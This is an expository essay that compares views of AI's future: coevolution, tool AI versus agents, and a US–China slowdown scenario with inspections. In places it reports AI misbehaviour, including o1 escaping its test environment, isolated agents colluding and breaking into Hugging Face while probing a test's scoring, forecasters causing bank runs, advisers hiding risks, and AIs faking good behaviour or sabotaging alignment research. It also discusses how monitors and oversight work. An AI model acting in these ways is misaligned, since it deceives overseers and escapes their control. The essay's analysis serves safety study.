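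AI could also change the contest between leaders and their subordinates without ending it. Senior Chinese officials judged provincial administrators partly by economic growth, and some administrators learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials relied on reports written by a language model instead, administrators could supply it with flattering documents. Farrell and Shalizi see benefits too, such as translating between the jargons of the American armed services or combining useful records now held in separate offices. Their "hesitant bet" is that AI will give those who run bureaucracies less control than its supporters hope and its critics fear.

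### When the technology acts by itself

Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that more data and computing power would not change this. They accepted that an artificial system might one day explore the world and form new goals as people do, but thought that existing systems were very far from doing so. Companies have since built agents on top of large models. Some of these agents complete research tasks without help, and some have caused hacking incidents.

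The comparison with bureaucracies holds up better. A tax office has no mind of its own, yet it demands payment, seizes property and can pursue a target that its founders would have thought absurd. Farrell and Shalizi observe that people have long spoken of markets and nations as if they had intentions. An AI agent could therefore be a social technology and still do things that nobody wanted. But a tax office is made of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go on strike. If AI agents did the same work, there would be fewer such people, and history would be a poor guide to how easily anyone could stop the agents.

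A second difficulty is that models may do more than reorganise what people have written, in which case they won't always depend on people for new knowledge. Developers can now train models on machine-made mathematical problems, and if OpenAI's mathematical papers turn out to be correct, a model has produced new mathematics. This wouldn't prove that the model is a mind, since people also make discoveries by combining old ideas, but it would go well beyond giving people access to one another's knowledge.

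### Many minds instead of one

The sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has since given AI agents a central place in his account. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been social, and reject the idea of a single mind becoming vastly more intelligent than everyone else. Their evidence includes findings that advanced models simulate a discussion among several participants when they reason, and that this makes the models' answers more accurate. They expect further progress to depend on how well people design institutions in which people and AI agents can cooperate and disagree on a large scale.

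A group can do better than its members when they make different mistakes. Suppose nine advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if the nine are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single copy. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, as Lambert observed of research agents, so a society of agents needs differences among its members, not just large numbers.

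A group needs a way to know who its members are. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and a site where agents publish papers. The agents that seemed to be conversing on the second site could have been a single agent, several helpers it controlled, or people pretending to be AI. A reader who thought they were independent would trust their agreement too much.

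*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* concludes that the explosion is in a real sense "already here", in the debates inside models, in teams of people and machines, and in growing populations of agents. This changes the meaning of Good's term but doesn't rule out the process he described, since a thousand cooperating agents could design better machines just as a single machine could. Spreading intelligence among many minds may make it easier to govern, because they can check one another, but it doesn't by itself slow progress.

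*Plurality* (2024), by the economist E. Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and many collaborators, builds a political programme on a similar idea. The name is a reply to Kurzweil's. Tang answered the phrase "the Singularity is near" with "the Plurality is here" in a job description written in verse on joining the government in 2016. Weyl and Tang want computers to help people with different views and ways of life work together while keeping those differences.

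The best-known example began in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Volunteers ran a public consultation called vTaiwan, using a program named Polis. Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They couldn't reply to a statement, so there was little to gain from insults. Polis grouped people who voted alike and showed everyone which statements had support in more than one group.

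Counting votes by group can change which statement ranks first. Suppose a consultation has one group of 60 people and another of 40. One statement is supported by 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, or 61 people in total. A second is supported by 60% of each group, or 60 people. An ordinary poll would rank the first statement higher. A score that multiplies the two shares, which is roughly how Polis can measure agreement across groups, gives the first statement 0.095 and the second 0.36. To score well, people have to write statements their opponents can accept.

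Uber's supporters and opponents in Taiwan found that they agreed on several points, such as proper insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers. The government drew on these points when it wrote new rules that allowed taxis to take bookings through apps. Uber still suspended its service in February 2017, after the government raised its fines. It returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies.

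The consultation is encouraging evidence that software can change how people argue and what a government hears. But it covered only one dispute, the participants chose to take part, there was no comparison group, and the government was free to ignore the result. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) warns that proposals to improve democracy with AI often make strong, unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption might be that opponents usually agree on things they haven't yet discovered. That seems to have been true of taxi insurance, but it may be false of abortion or a disputed border.

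### Forecasts, descriptions and plans

The idea that people and machines coevolve rules out few futures. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe an "intelligence expansion" that began with the first human tools. They define it to include both gradual growth and an explosion of the kind Good imagined. They also expect the distinction between the natural and the artificial to blur, so the coevolution they describe could end in something close to Kurzweil's future.

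The later accounts are easier to assess separately, because some of them are mainly descriptions and others are plans.

| Account | What it mainly offers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | A description, with a forecast of closer symbiosis | Machines that flourish without people's help |
| Pedreschi and colleagues | A research programme | Data showing that retraining adds little to a recommender's first effect |
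| Farrell and Shalizi | A description, with a cautious bet | Agencies run by AI that leaders can control precisely |
| Evans and colleagues | A plan for institutions, and a new meaning for "explosion" | One model that consistently beats mixed groups of people and agents |
| Weyl and Tang | A political programme | Repeated consultations that find no agreement or that governments ignore |

Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to predict the future, and they think arguments about when AGI will arrive distract researchers from what is happening now. That is reasonable for scholars planning their research, but a government deciding what to prepare for needs some idea of what is likely, not just a description of the present.

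An obvious objection to all these accounts is that they assume institutions can keep up. Farrell and colleagues have a partial reply. Editors, libel laws and peer review limited the harm that print could do, and deposit insurance made banking safer, but people inside and outside the industries had to work for these safeguards for a long time and keep revising them. On this view, keeping up is a task that societies can fail at. The reply is weaker because such safeguards can come late. The United States introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and a society can learn from its failures in this way only if it survives them. If a legislature takes five years to respond to a system that its developers replace every year, its law will always fit a system five generations old.

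Institutions might respond faster if they used AI themselves. A ministry could read every public comment within a day, for example, or run a consultation like Taiwan's whenever a dispute arose. This is probably the best answer to the objection, and it's close to what Evans and colleagues propose. But the ministry would depend on summaries that miss some things. It would also have to want to hear from the public, and an institution that no longer needed people's work or taxes would have less reason to listen.

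### What coevolution changes in Kurzweil's account

None of these writers gives a rate of change, and coevolution needn't be gradual. Lee notes that species can change quickly after a disruption, and he saw the same in the 2020 pandemic, when much of social life moved online within weeks. Different parts of the process also run at different speeds. Farrell and Shalizi note that companies can retrain the models behind advertising and social media cheaply and often, while the largest language models are so expensive that developers update them infrequently.

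Lee agrees with Kurzweil that tools help to make better tools, and he says his own productivity as a programmer rose by orders of magnitude in ten years. He disagrees about which tools survive. Kurzweil's trend measures computation per dollar, but in Lee's account a technically excellent program can die out because nobody passes it on. Cheap computing therefore makes many futures possible, and users, voters and companies select among them, often without meaning to.

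People and machines stay physically separate in most of these accounts, although Lee thinks the mind has extended beyond the skull since the invention of writing. He tells a story in which the physicist Richard Feynman objected when a historian called his notes a record of his thinking, saying that the thinking had happened on the paper as well as in his head. The experiment on X also complicates the idea that switching a machine off would test whether people are separate from it. Users were plainly still themselves without the algorithm, but some kept opinions it had encouraged, so a machine can change what people want without any link to the brain.

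A runaway is less likely while machines and people depend on each other, because people can stop using a harmful product, sue its maker or vote for new rules. But users and voters can respond only to what reaches them, so these checks and slow adoption both do little to restrain a closed loop inside a company.

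## AI built as a tool or a service

Users and voters have little say over what happens inside an AI company, but the company's designers choose what kind of system to build. Several writers have proposed systems that would be extremely capable but would not act on their own. Tool AI answers questions, makes predictions or produces designs when someone asks, and leaves the decisions and actions to people. If tool AI could provide most of what people want from advanced AI, they would have much less reason to build general agents.

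### Karnofsky's tool

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small American charity, hoped to make a future superintelligent agent safe by designing its goals carefully. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend it to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before switching the agent on. He admitted he had no tight argument for this estimate.

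Karnofsky thought Google Maps was a better model. It compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and tricking her into following it would not serve any goal of the program.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and other options that scored well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. He concluded that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

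He also considered whether a tool could improve itself or collect data without becoming an agent. A tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could explain what it needed and why, and a person could decide whether to collect it. He accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power before rivals did, but thought this called for security measures against such people rather than a theory of good goals.

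Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that tool AI would be far from trivial to build and was not obviously how AGI should or would develop, according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from eleven years later. One difficulty is that the user depends on the AI's description of a plan. *Tools versus agents* points out that a dangerous plan might consist of harmless-looking steps, such as funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. The user would learn of the danger only if the AI mentioned it, and to do that well the AI would need a good idea of what people care about.

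Google Maps avoids this difficulty because a driver cares about only a few things and can see the road. Someone who asks for a plan to end a recession can't check the answer as directly. But a poor description of the plan does no harm until a person acts on it, which leaves time to ask more questions or have another AI criticise the plan.

### Drexler's many services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. His simplest example is translation. An excellent translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is finished once it has produced the text, and it doesn't need any plans for the future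 of the world.

Some of the services would build other services. If a hospital wanted a system for planning operations, one service would interpret the request and ask for clarification, others would design and test the system, and others would monitor it in use. Together, the services could then learn to do almost anything, even if no single service could.

Drexler separates the ability to learn from competence. If an injury stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new memories, she would still be a brilliant engineer. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer learns. They can test this version thoroughly before anyone uses it, which would be much harder if it kept changing.

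AI could still progress very quickly in this future. If AI can automate any task that people do, it can automate each task in AI research, and the resulting tools will speed up the rest. Drexler expects this loop to run "at a pace that, while readily controlled, has no obvious limits". People would guide and monitor basic research from outside the loop, so they wouldn't slow it down. He accepts much of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but not the single ultraintelligent machine that Good expected to drive it.

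People would be more closely involved in applications. An architect, for example, has to tell a design service what kind of building she wants. Drexler's confidence depends on a clear separation between these applications and basic research, which would produce only algorithms and other building blocks. That separation is convincing for a better way of compressing images, but less so for a general model that can act in the world as soon as someone connects it to a computer. Narayanan, who regards a closed research loop as the point where people could lose control, would presumably want people inside Drexler's loop too.

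Drexler also explains how developers could train an AI adviser without teaching it to manipulate its clients. Suppose a plan is worth 100 to anyone who follows it. Half of clients accept it when the adviser describes it honestly, but 90% accept it when the adviser hides the risks. If developers reward the adviser for its average results, an honest adviser scores 50 and one that hides the risks scores 90. If they reward it only for how well the plan would work if accepted, both score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the risks. He warns that companies may still sell whichever adviser customers find most appealing, even if its advice is bad.

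He expects people to keep making the most important decisions themselves. Missile defence and financial trading happen too fast for human approval, so competition will push people to hand them over to machines. Strategy allows more time, and a machine that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. Even a nuclear strategy that calls for an immediate response can take years to write. This argument is strongest for presidents and chief executives, who have authority to defend. A middle manager whose employer wants to cut costs has much less power to stop a machine from taking over her decisions.

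### Scientist AI

While Drexler relies on boundaries between tasks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to keep goals out of the system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict what happens in the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

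A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month. If an AI publishes that forecast, its average Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.09. If it instead publishes a forecast of 99%, and this frightens customers into withdrawing so much money that the bank becomes 99% likely to fail, its average score will be about 0.01. An AI trained to improve its score on published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs.

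Bengio and colleagues describe two precautions against this kind of influence. The training objective would be fixed and independent of the system's interactions with the real world, so the system couldn't earn a better score by changing events. Users could also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast, to which the right answer would be 10%. Neither precaution limits what users do with the answers. Someone who asks which rumour would ruin a bank may get a true answer and spread the rumour.

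The proposal would also let Scientist AI check the actions of existing agents. It could estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the checker catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. It would stop 99 harmful actions and 9,999 safe ones. At two minutes per action, people would need about 337 hours to review the blocked actions, compared with more than 33,000 hours to review all one million. One harmful action would still get through, which might be acceptable in a company's billing department but not in a laboratory that handles viruses.

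Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a research tool for building smarter AI, including superintelligent AI, more safely. Their proposal therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, but it changes how people might reach it.

### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for prohibiting the most dangerous kind of AI, which combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, defines AGI by this combination. A driverless car, by contrast, is autonomous and intelligent but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-4 is general and intelligent but has little autonomy.

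Aguirre's idea of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's. A driverless car chooses and carries out its own actions, so Karnofsky would call it an agent, but Aguirre would allow it because it can do only one job. His full essay, Keep the Future Human, claims that such systems can give people almost everything they want from AI. That is plausible in medicine, where AlphaFold helps researchers without running their laboratories. It is less plausible for someone who wants an assistant to handle any errand without supervision, because that convenience comes from the combination Aguirre would ban.

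The ban would last until developers could guarantee that such systems were secure. To enforce it, Aguirre proposes hard limits on computing power, stronger legal liability and comprehensive safety standards. Limiting computing power restricts how intelligent a system can become but does little to prevent autonomy. A short program can make a model autonomous by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, carrying out that step and returning the result. GPT-4 therefore had every property in the banned combination except autonomy, and adding autonomy took no further training.

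The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, has published a more detailed picture of a world that takes this path. The scenario, released in August 2025 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*, runs to 2035 and describes powerful systems with limited agency that help people without acting autonomously. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the report, interviewing researchers and revising it in response to their comments. One of its ideas is for public funds to own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay the dividends to citizens, who could then keep an income, and perhaps some influence, even if their labour became less valuable.

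Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes its scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements". In the discussion below the launch announcement, someone from the project says that people saw tool AI as a great solution, but mostly an interim one that would keep the option of developing AGI later, once society was better prepared. Licklider also described an interim, but he expected it to end when machines became good enough. With tool AI, people would decide when to end it.

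| Proposal | What people build | Who acts | What holds the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Software that scores options and explains them | The user | Programmers leave out the instruction to act |
| Drexler | Many bounded services, some of which build others | People decide strategy; services do tasks | Narrow tasks, testing and little demand for riskier systems |
| Bengio and colleagues | A system that explains and predicts | People, or agents that the system checks | A fixed training objective and limits on questions |
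| Aguirre | AI without the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | People, and some narrow machines | Computing limits, liability and safety standards |
| Foresight Institute | Advanced tools with limited agency | People | Human oversight and democratic control |

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if someone builds an excellent tool, its users may prefer an agent. The best-known case for this is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and AI. The "want" in the title is a joke about incentives. Branwen argues that agents will be more useful than tools and will also become more intelligent.

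The economic argument begins with the time people take to approve an AI's actions. Suppose an AI proposes 60 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. She can judge only 30, so half of the AI's output goes unused. If a new version proposes 600 an hour, she still judges only 30, and 95% goes unused. Her review holds the AI back more as it improves, while a competitor who lets the AI act without approval can use all 600. Gwern's example is financial trading, where Amdahl's law limits a firm to twice its present speed if human oversight accounts for half of the delay in each decision.

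Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. People who approve a machine's suggestions all day also lose the skill to judge them, and eventually introduce more errors than they correct, as happened in chess. He thinks this is happening to the pilots who supervise American military drones, as operational pressure pushes them to approve the machines' decisions without scrutiny.

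Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are worth much more than others. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature at which an alloy melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, to within one degree. If it chooses each test itself, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 on average to narrow the range as far. Gwern finds the same advantage in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, exploring positions that no person had recorded, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

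He also offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so it can always match the tool and can beat it whenever action would help. The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, and a buyer who fears a rare disaster may prefer a slightly less capable system that can't cause one by itself.

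### Replies to Gwern

People can approve several actions at once. Suppose the person in the example judges whole plans of 20 actions and spends ten minutes on each plan. She can review six plans, or 120 actions, an hour, which is twice what the original AI proposes. Drexler's division between strategy and tactics works similarly. But once she approves a plan, the AI carries out the 20 steps itself, so it acts as an agent until the plan is finished. She may also miss an error she would have noticed when judging a single step. So although she still controls the aim, the arrangement loses some of the tool's safety.

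The advantage in learning is also less decisive than it looks. If an alloy needs only ten tests, the AI can suggest each one and a chemist can run it, as Karnofsky proposed. A person couldn't carry out every move in the enormous number of games AlphaGo played against itself, but moves on a simulated board affect nobody. Drexler's separation of learning from competence allows developers to let an AI act freely in simulations and then release a fixed version that only gives advice. But few situations are as easy to simulate as a board game. A system that learned to negotiate only against simulated people might do badly against real ones.

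Another reply is that most of the intelligence in a language model comes from learning to predict text. Developers spent nearly all of the computation for models like GPT-3.5 on this training, and relatively little on turning the result into a chatbot. This was a good argument for tool AI in 2023, but it is weaker now that developers invest much more in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the rewards. Gwern also observes that a model can learn to imitate agents by predicting text about them, so a model trained only on prediction may still act like an agent.

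Whether a company has a person check its AI's actions depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute check costs $2. If 1% of actions contain a serious error and the reviewer catches half of these errors, it takes 200 checks, or $400, to prevent one error. Checking then saves the company money only if the average error costs it more than $400. If half of the damage falls on people the company doesn't have to compensate, the average error has to do more than $800 of damage before checking is worthwhile for the company. Aguirre's proposal for stronger liability would bring the threshold back to $400, but it wouldn't help with a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

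### The move to agents

By 2023 developers were already trying to turn language models into agents. A participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because agents had so much economic value. The next three years strengthened that judgement. Companies used agents to write software and do research even though OpenAI's own figures show that the agents often failed. Gwern had expected people to prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools, and many companies seem to have preferred them even when they were unreliable.

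*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, says developers make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also claims that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be more effective makes it behave more like an agent. Its evidence includes an OpenAI model, o1, that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But developers had trained o1 to solve hard problems and had given it access to a computer. Its behaviour shows that effective problem-solvers can exceed their instructions, and is weaker evidence about a system trained in the way Bengio and colleagues propose.

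In a much more serious incident in July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

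The incident supports Aguirre's concern about combining autonomy with general ability. The agents had a limited task, but in pursuing it they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. The incident also weakens the idea that developers can safely let AI act during development and release only a tool, because these agents did damage before any customer used them.

Drexler had argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The incident is some evidence against this claim, but not a clean test of it, because he was discussing systems that answer questions under conditions that developers choose to prevent collusion, and OpenAI's attempt at isolation failed. If the AI had been a tool that only listed the steps of an attack, a person would have had to carry them out. That would probably have prevented this incident, but not one in which the person wanted to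 attack Hugging Face.

Some of the record does not support Gwern's view. Even at Anthropic, Claude was not yet completing research tasks autonomously in August 2026. Drexler's picture of AI research also fits the record fairly well. Developers still train models and release them in fixed versions, and automation has spread through separate research tasks instead of arriving as one machine that redesigns itself.

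Drexler also expected specialised services to do most of the work, but companies now build a few general models and adapt them to thousands of jobs. In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he restated his model with large language models in mind, still treating general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This remains a reasonable description of how companies use the models. But when the same model can translate letters and write software, a translation service built on it stays within bounds only because someone has restricted it.

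Scientist AI has the least evidence behind it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it has no results to compare with those of the agents that companies already sell. A fair test would show whether Scientist AI predicts as accurately as an ordinary model of the same cost, and whether it stays free of goals as it becomes more capable. If it did worse than agents at science, it could still be worth using to check their actions, since it would only need to recognise harmful ones.

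### A forecast or a rule

Karnofsky presented tool AI partly as a forecast. He thought it should be the default because almost all software already worked as a tool. That was a reasonable inference in 2012, but companies could not yet sell general agents. They began selling them once they could, so the forecast was wrong about what developers choose to build.

Drexler's forecast was narrower. He saw little incentive to build agents that transform themselves without limit, and he always expected services to include stable agents for particular tasks. Most commercial agents of 2026 are closer to these than to the machines he warned about. He may still have underestimated the demand for more open-ended agents. A publisher who wants a translation needs only a service that translates, but an investor who wants to be richer might pay a great deal for an agent that looks for any way to make money.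 Drexler notes that comprehensive services could build such agents "absent imposed constraints", and he hopes that equally capable security services would contain them.

An essay in Prospect criticizes most of the AI industry for treating AGI as inevitable and ignoring the choice between AGI and AI designed as a tool for people. The criticism is fair, since the technology does not force a company to give a model control of a computer. But each company makes its choice knowing that its rivals may choose differently. It now looks as though governments would have to enforce tool AI, at least for the most capable systems. Gwern allows that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to use them.

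A rule against general agents would also need public support. A participant in the discussion of the Foresight scenario reported that banning AI agents had received one vote out of 39 in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about advanced AI. The sample was small, and the question implied a permanent ban, which is harder to accept than a temporary one. The survey also predated the Hugging Face incident. Still, if so few people there wanted a ban, a legislature would probably have been hard to persuade.

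Regulators would then have to decide what counts as high autonomy. A rule that allowed agents to work for up to an hour without approval would be simple to state, but a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour. A rule about actions might work better, such as a law requiring a named person to approve any payment above a certain size, any change to a power grid and any order for dangerous biological material. This would not affect most agents, so it would fall well short of Aguirre's proposal, but an inspector could check whether the approvals had happened.

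### How far tools lead from Kurzweil's future

A world of AI tools could change almost as fast as Kurzweil expects, or even faster. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the speed of automated research. If the AI services he describes improved themselves that quickly, people might be unable to foresee the results, even though every service did only what someone had asked. This could still be a singularity by Vinge's definition. Progress would be slower in Karnofsky's version because a person has to judge each proposal. Aguirre and the Foresight Institute would give up some speed for safety, though they expect tools to keep advancing science.

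Drexler's explanation of progress is close to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, since AI tools help to build the next AI tools. Unlike Kurzweil, he thinks developers build these tools to meet demand for particular services. Aguirre thinks competition currently drives developers towards AGI, and he wants law to redirect that competition.

A tool needs someone else to consider its advice, so people and machines remain separate. Kurzweil's brain link would remove that separation. If a machine's suggestion reached a person as one of her own thoughts, she might never get the chance to consider it as advice and refuse it.

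Karnofsky would prevent runaway improvement by stopping it after a set number of rounds, and Aguirre would do so by limiting computing power. Drexler relies on people monitoring the research loop, and Bengio and colleagues rely on AI that has no goals of its own. These safeguards depend on developers continuing to use them even after a competitor has gained an advantage by leaving them out. A country could legally require its own companies to keep the safeguards, but it would need an agreement with other governments to remove the temptation to drop them.

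## Slowing AI by international agreement

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has worked out in detail what an agreement between governments might look like. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and inspect each other's data centres. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

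### How the deal would work

In the scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while companies and countries are racing. It won't slow down alone, because China might overtake it, so the president proposes a joint deal. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't one of its authors, says China might accept because its leaders have similar fears about disruption and disaster. They are also behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

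Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They trace existing chips through power use and sales records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other government can audit. In the early 2030s companies resume training under a limit on what their models can do, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when it reaches about the level of the best human experts.

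### What inspectors would check

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates data centres that serve customers from those used for research. Customer data centres run only approved models, and nothing can leave them except the models' answers, so most conversations stay private. Research data centres keep logs of all code, experiments and AI reasoning, which anyone in the world can ask to see. Only a few things stay secret, mainly the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

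To prevent theft of the weights, the research sites can send out only about one megabyte per second. Alexander says that smuggling a model out would take decades. At that rate, though, a terabyte would take less than twelve days, so the theft would take decades only if the model filled hundreds of terabytes or the thief got a small share of the connection. Under the plan, the connection's capacity would be auctioned and everything sent over it would be published, which makes a small share more likely.

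Inspectors couldn't examine every calculation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that copy the data passing between chips. The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the calculations. If one record in 100 came from a forbidden training run, 500 checks would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 5%.

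This equipment doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unresolved questions, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a device splits it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the firm is building on a single rack of NVIDIA chips. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, little more than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

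Undeclared chips are a harder problem. One group of researchers thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if a government hid the rest, it would need more than a decade to build a secret military AI with them.

That estimate depends on how fast training methods improve. The hidden 1.5% is about one sixty-seventh of all the chips. If published research doubled what each chip could do every year, after about six years the secret project would match the whole world's effort at the time of the deal. If each doubling took two years, it would need about twelve. The team expects roughly 67% of new methods to leak under its preferred system, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. Its main answer is to discourage the discovery of new methods and get most of the allowed progress from more chips. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members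 had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains quite uncertain.

### What the added years are for

The slowdown is meant to allow time for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Kokotajlo thinks this can't be done in a few months, mainly because some failures are hidden. A capable AI with the wrong aims might notice that they differ from what people intended and behave well until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't rely on testing each model and fixing what went wrong.

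*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the research programme from the same interview. Developers first confine their AI systems, get independently trained systems to watch one another, and pay people to attack the defences. They then train expert-level systems that seem honest, and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need only a few years.

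People need AI researchers that are already trustworthy in order to learn how to make AI trustworthy. Guards and monitors can stop a system from escaping, but they are less useful against research that the system has deliberately made subtly wrong. Alexander recognises this problem and hopes that expert-level systems will be similar enough to today's that current methods will work fairly well. If they aren't, the deal allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

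The authors give something like their plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. The authors worry most about bad decisions by governments and companies, so they would accept more leaks in exchange for public scrutiny.

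They also think going much slower would be dangerous. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and he expects a deal on AI to break down eventually too. Chips keep improving, and pandemics or nuclear war could happen while people wait for AI that might have helped prevent them.

### A slowdown with 80% growth

The economy would still grow quickly during the agreement. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, even though governments limit growth in chip and robot production to fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit under which the economy can at most double each year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" from the new wealth.

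An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. In a footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader below the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or 70% a year on average. The reviewer thinks annual growth of 30% to 60% is more likely. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030, and even in their "extreme" scenario growth reaches only 15% a year.

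| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Size of the economy after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | An ordinary good decade | 1.3 |
| 15% | Jones and colleagues, extreme scenario | 4 |
| 30–60% | The reviewer's guess | 14–110 |
| 70% | The scenario's footnote | 200 |
| 100% | The limit of one doubling a year | 1,024 |

The details are less certain than their precision suggests. In Alexander's account, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, while the reviewer gives $45,000 for 2032. But even the growth in the reviewer's lowest guess would be faster than any large country has ever sustained.

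Kokotajlo expects social life to change less than these figures imply, because people will still think at their usual speed. But he predicts that political parties and ideologies will break up and re-form within a few years, in ways he finds hard to foresee. The pause itself might come close to a singularity by Vinge's definition.

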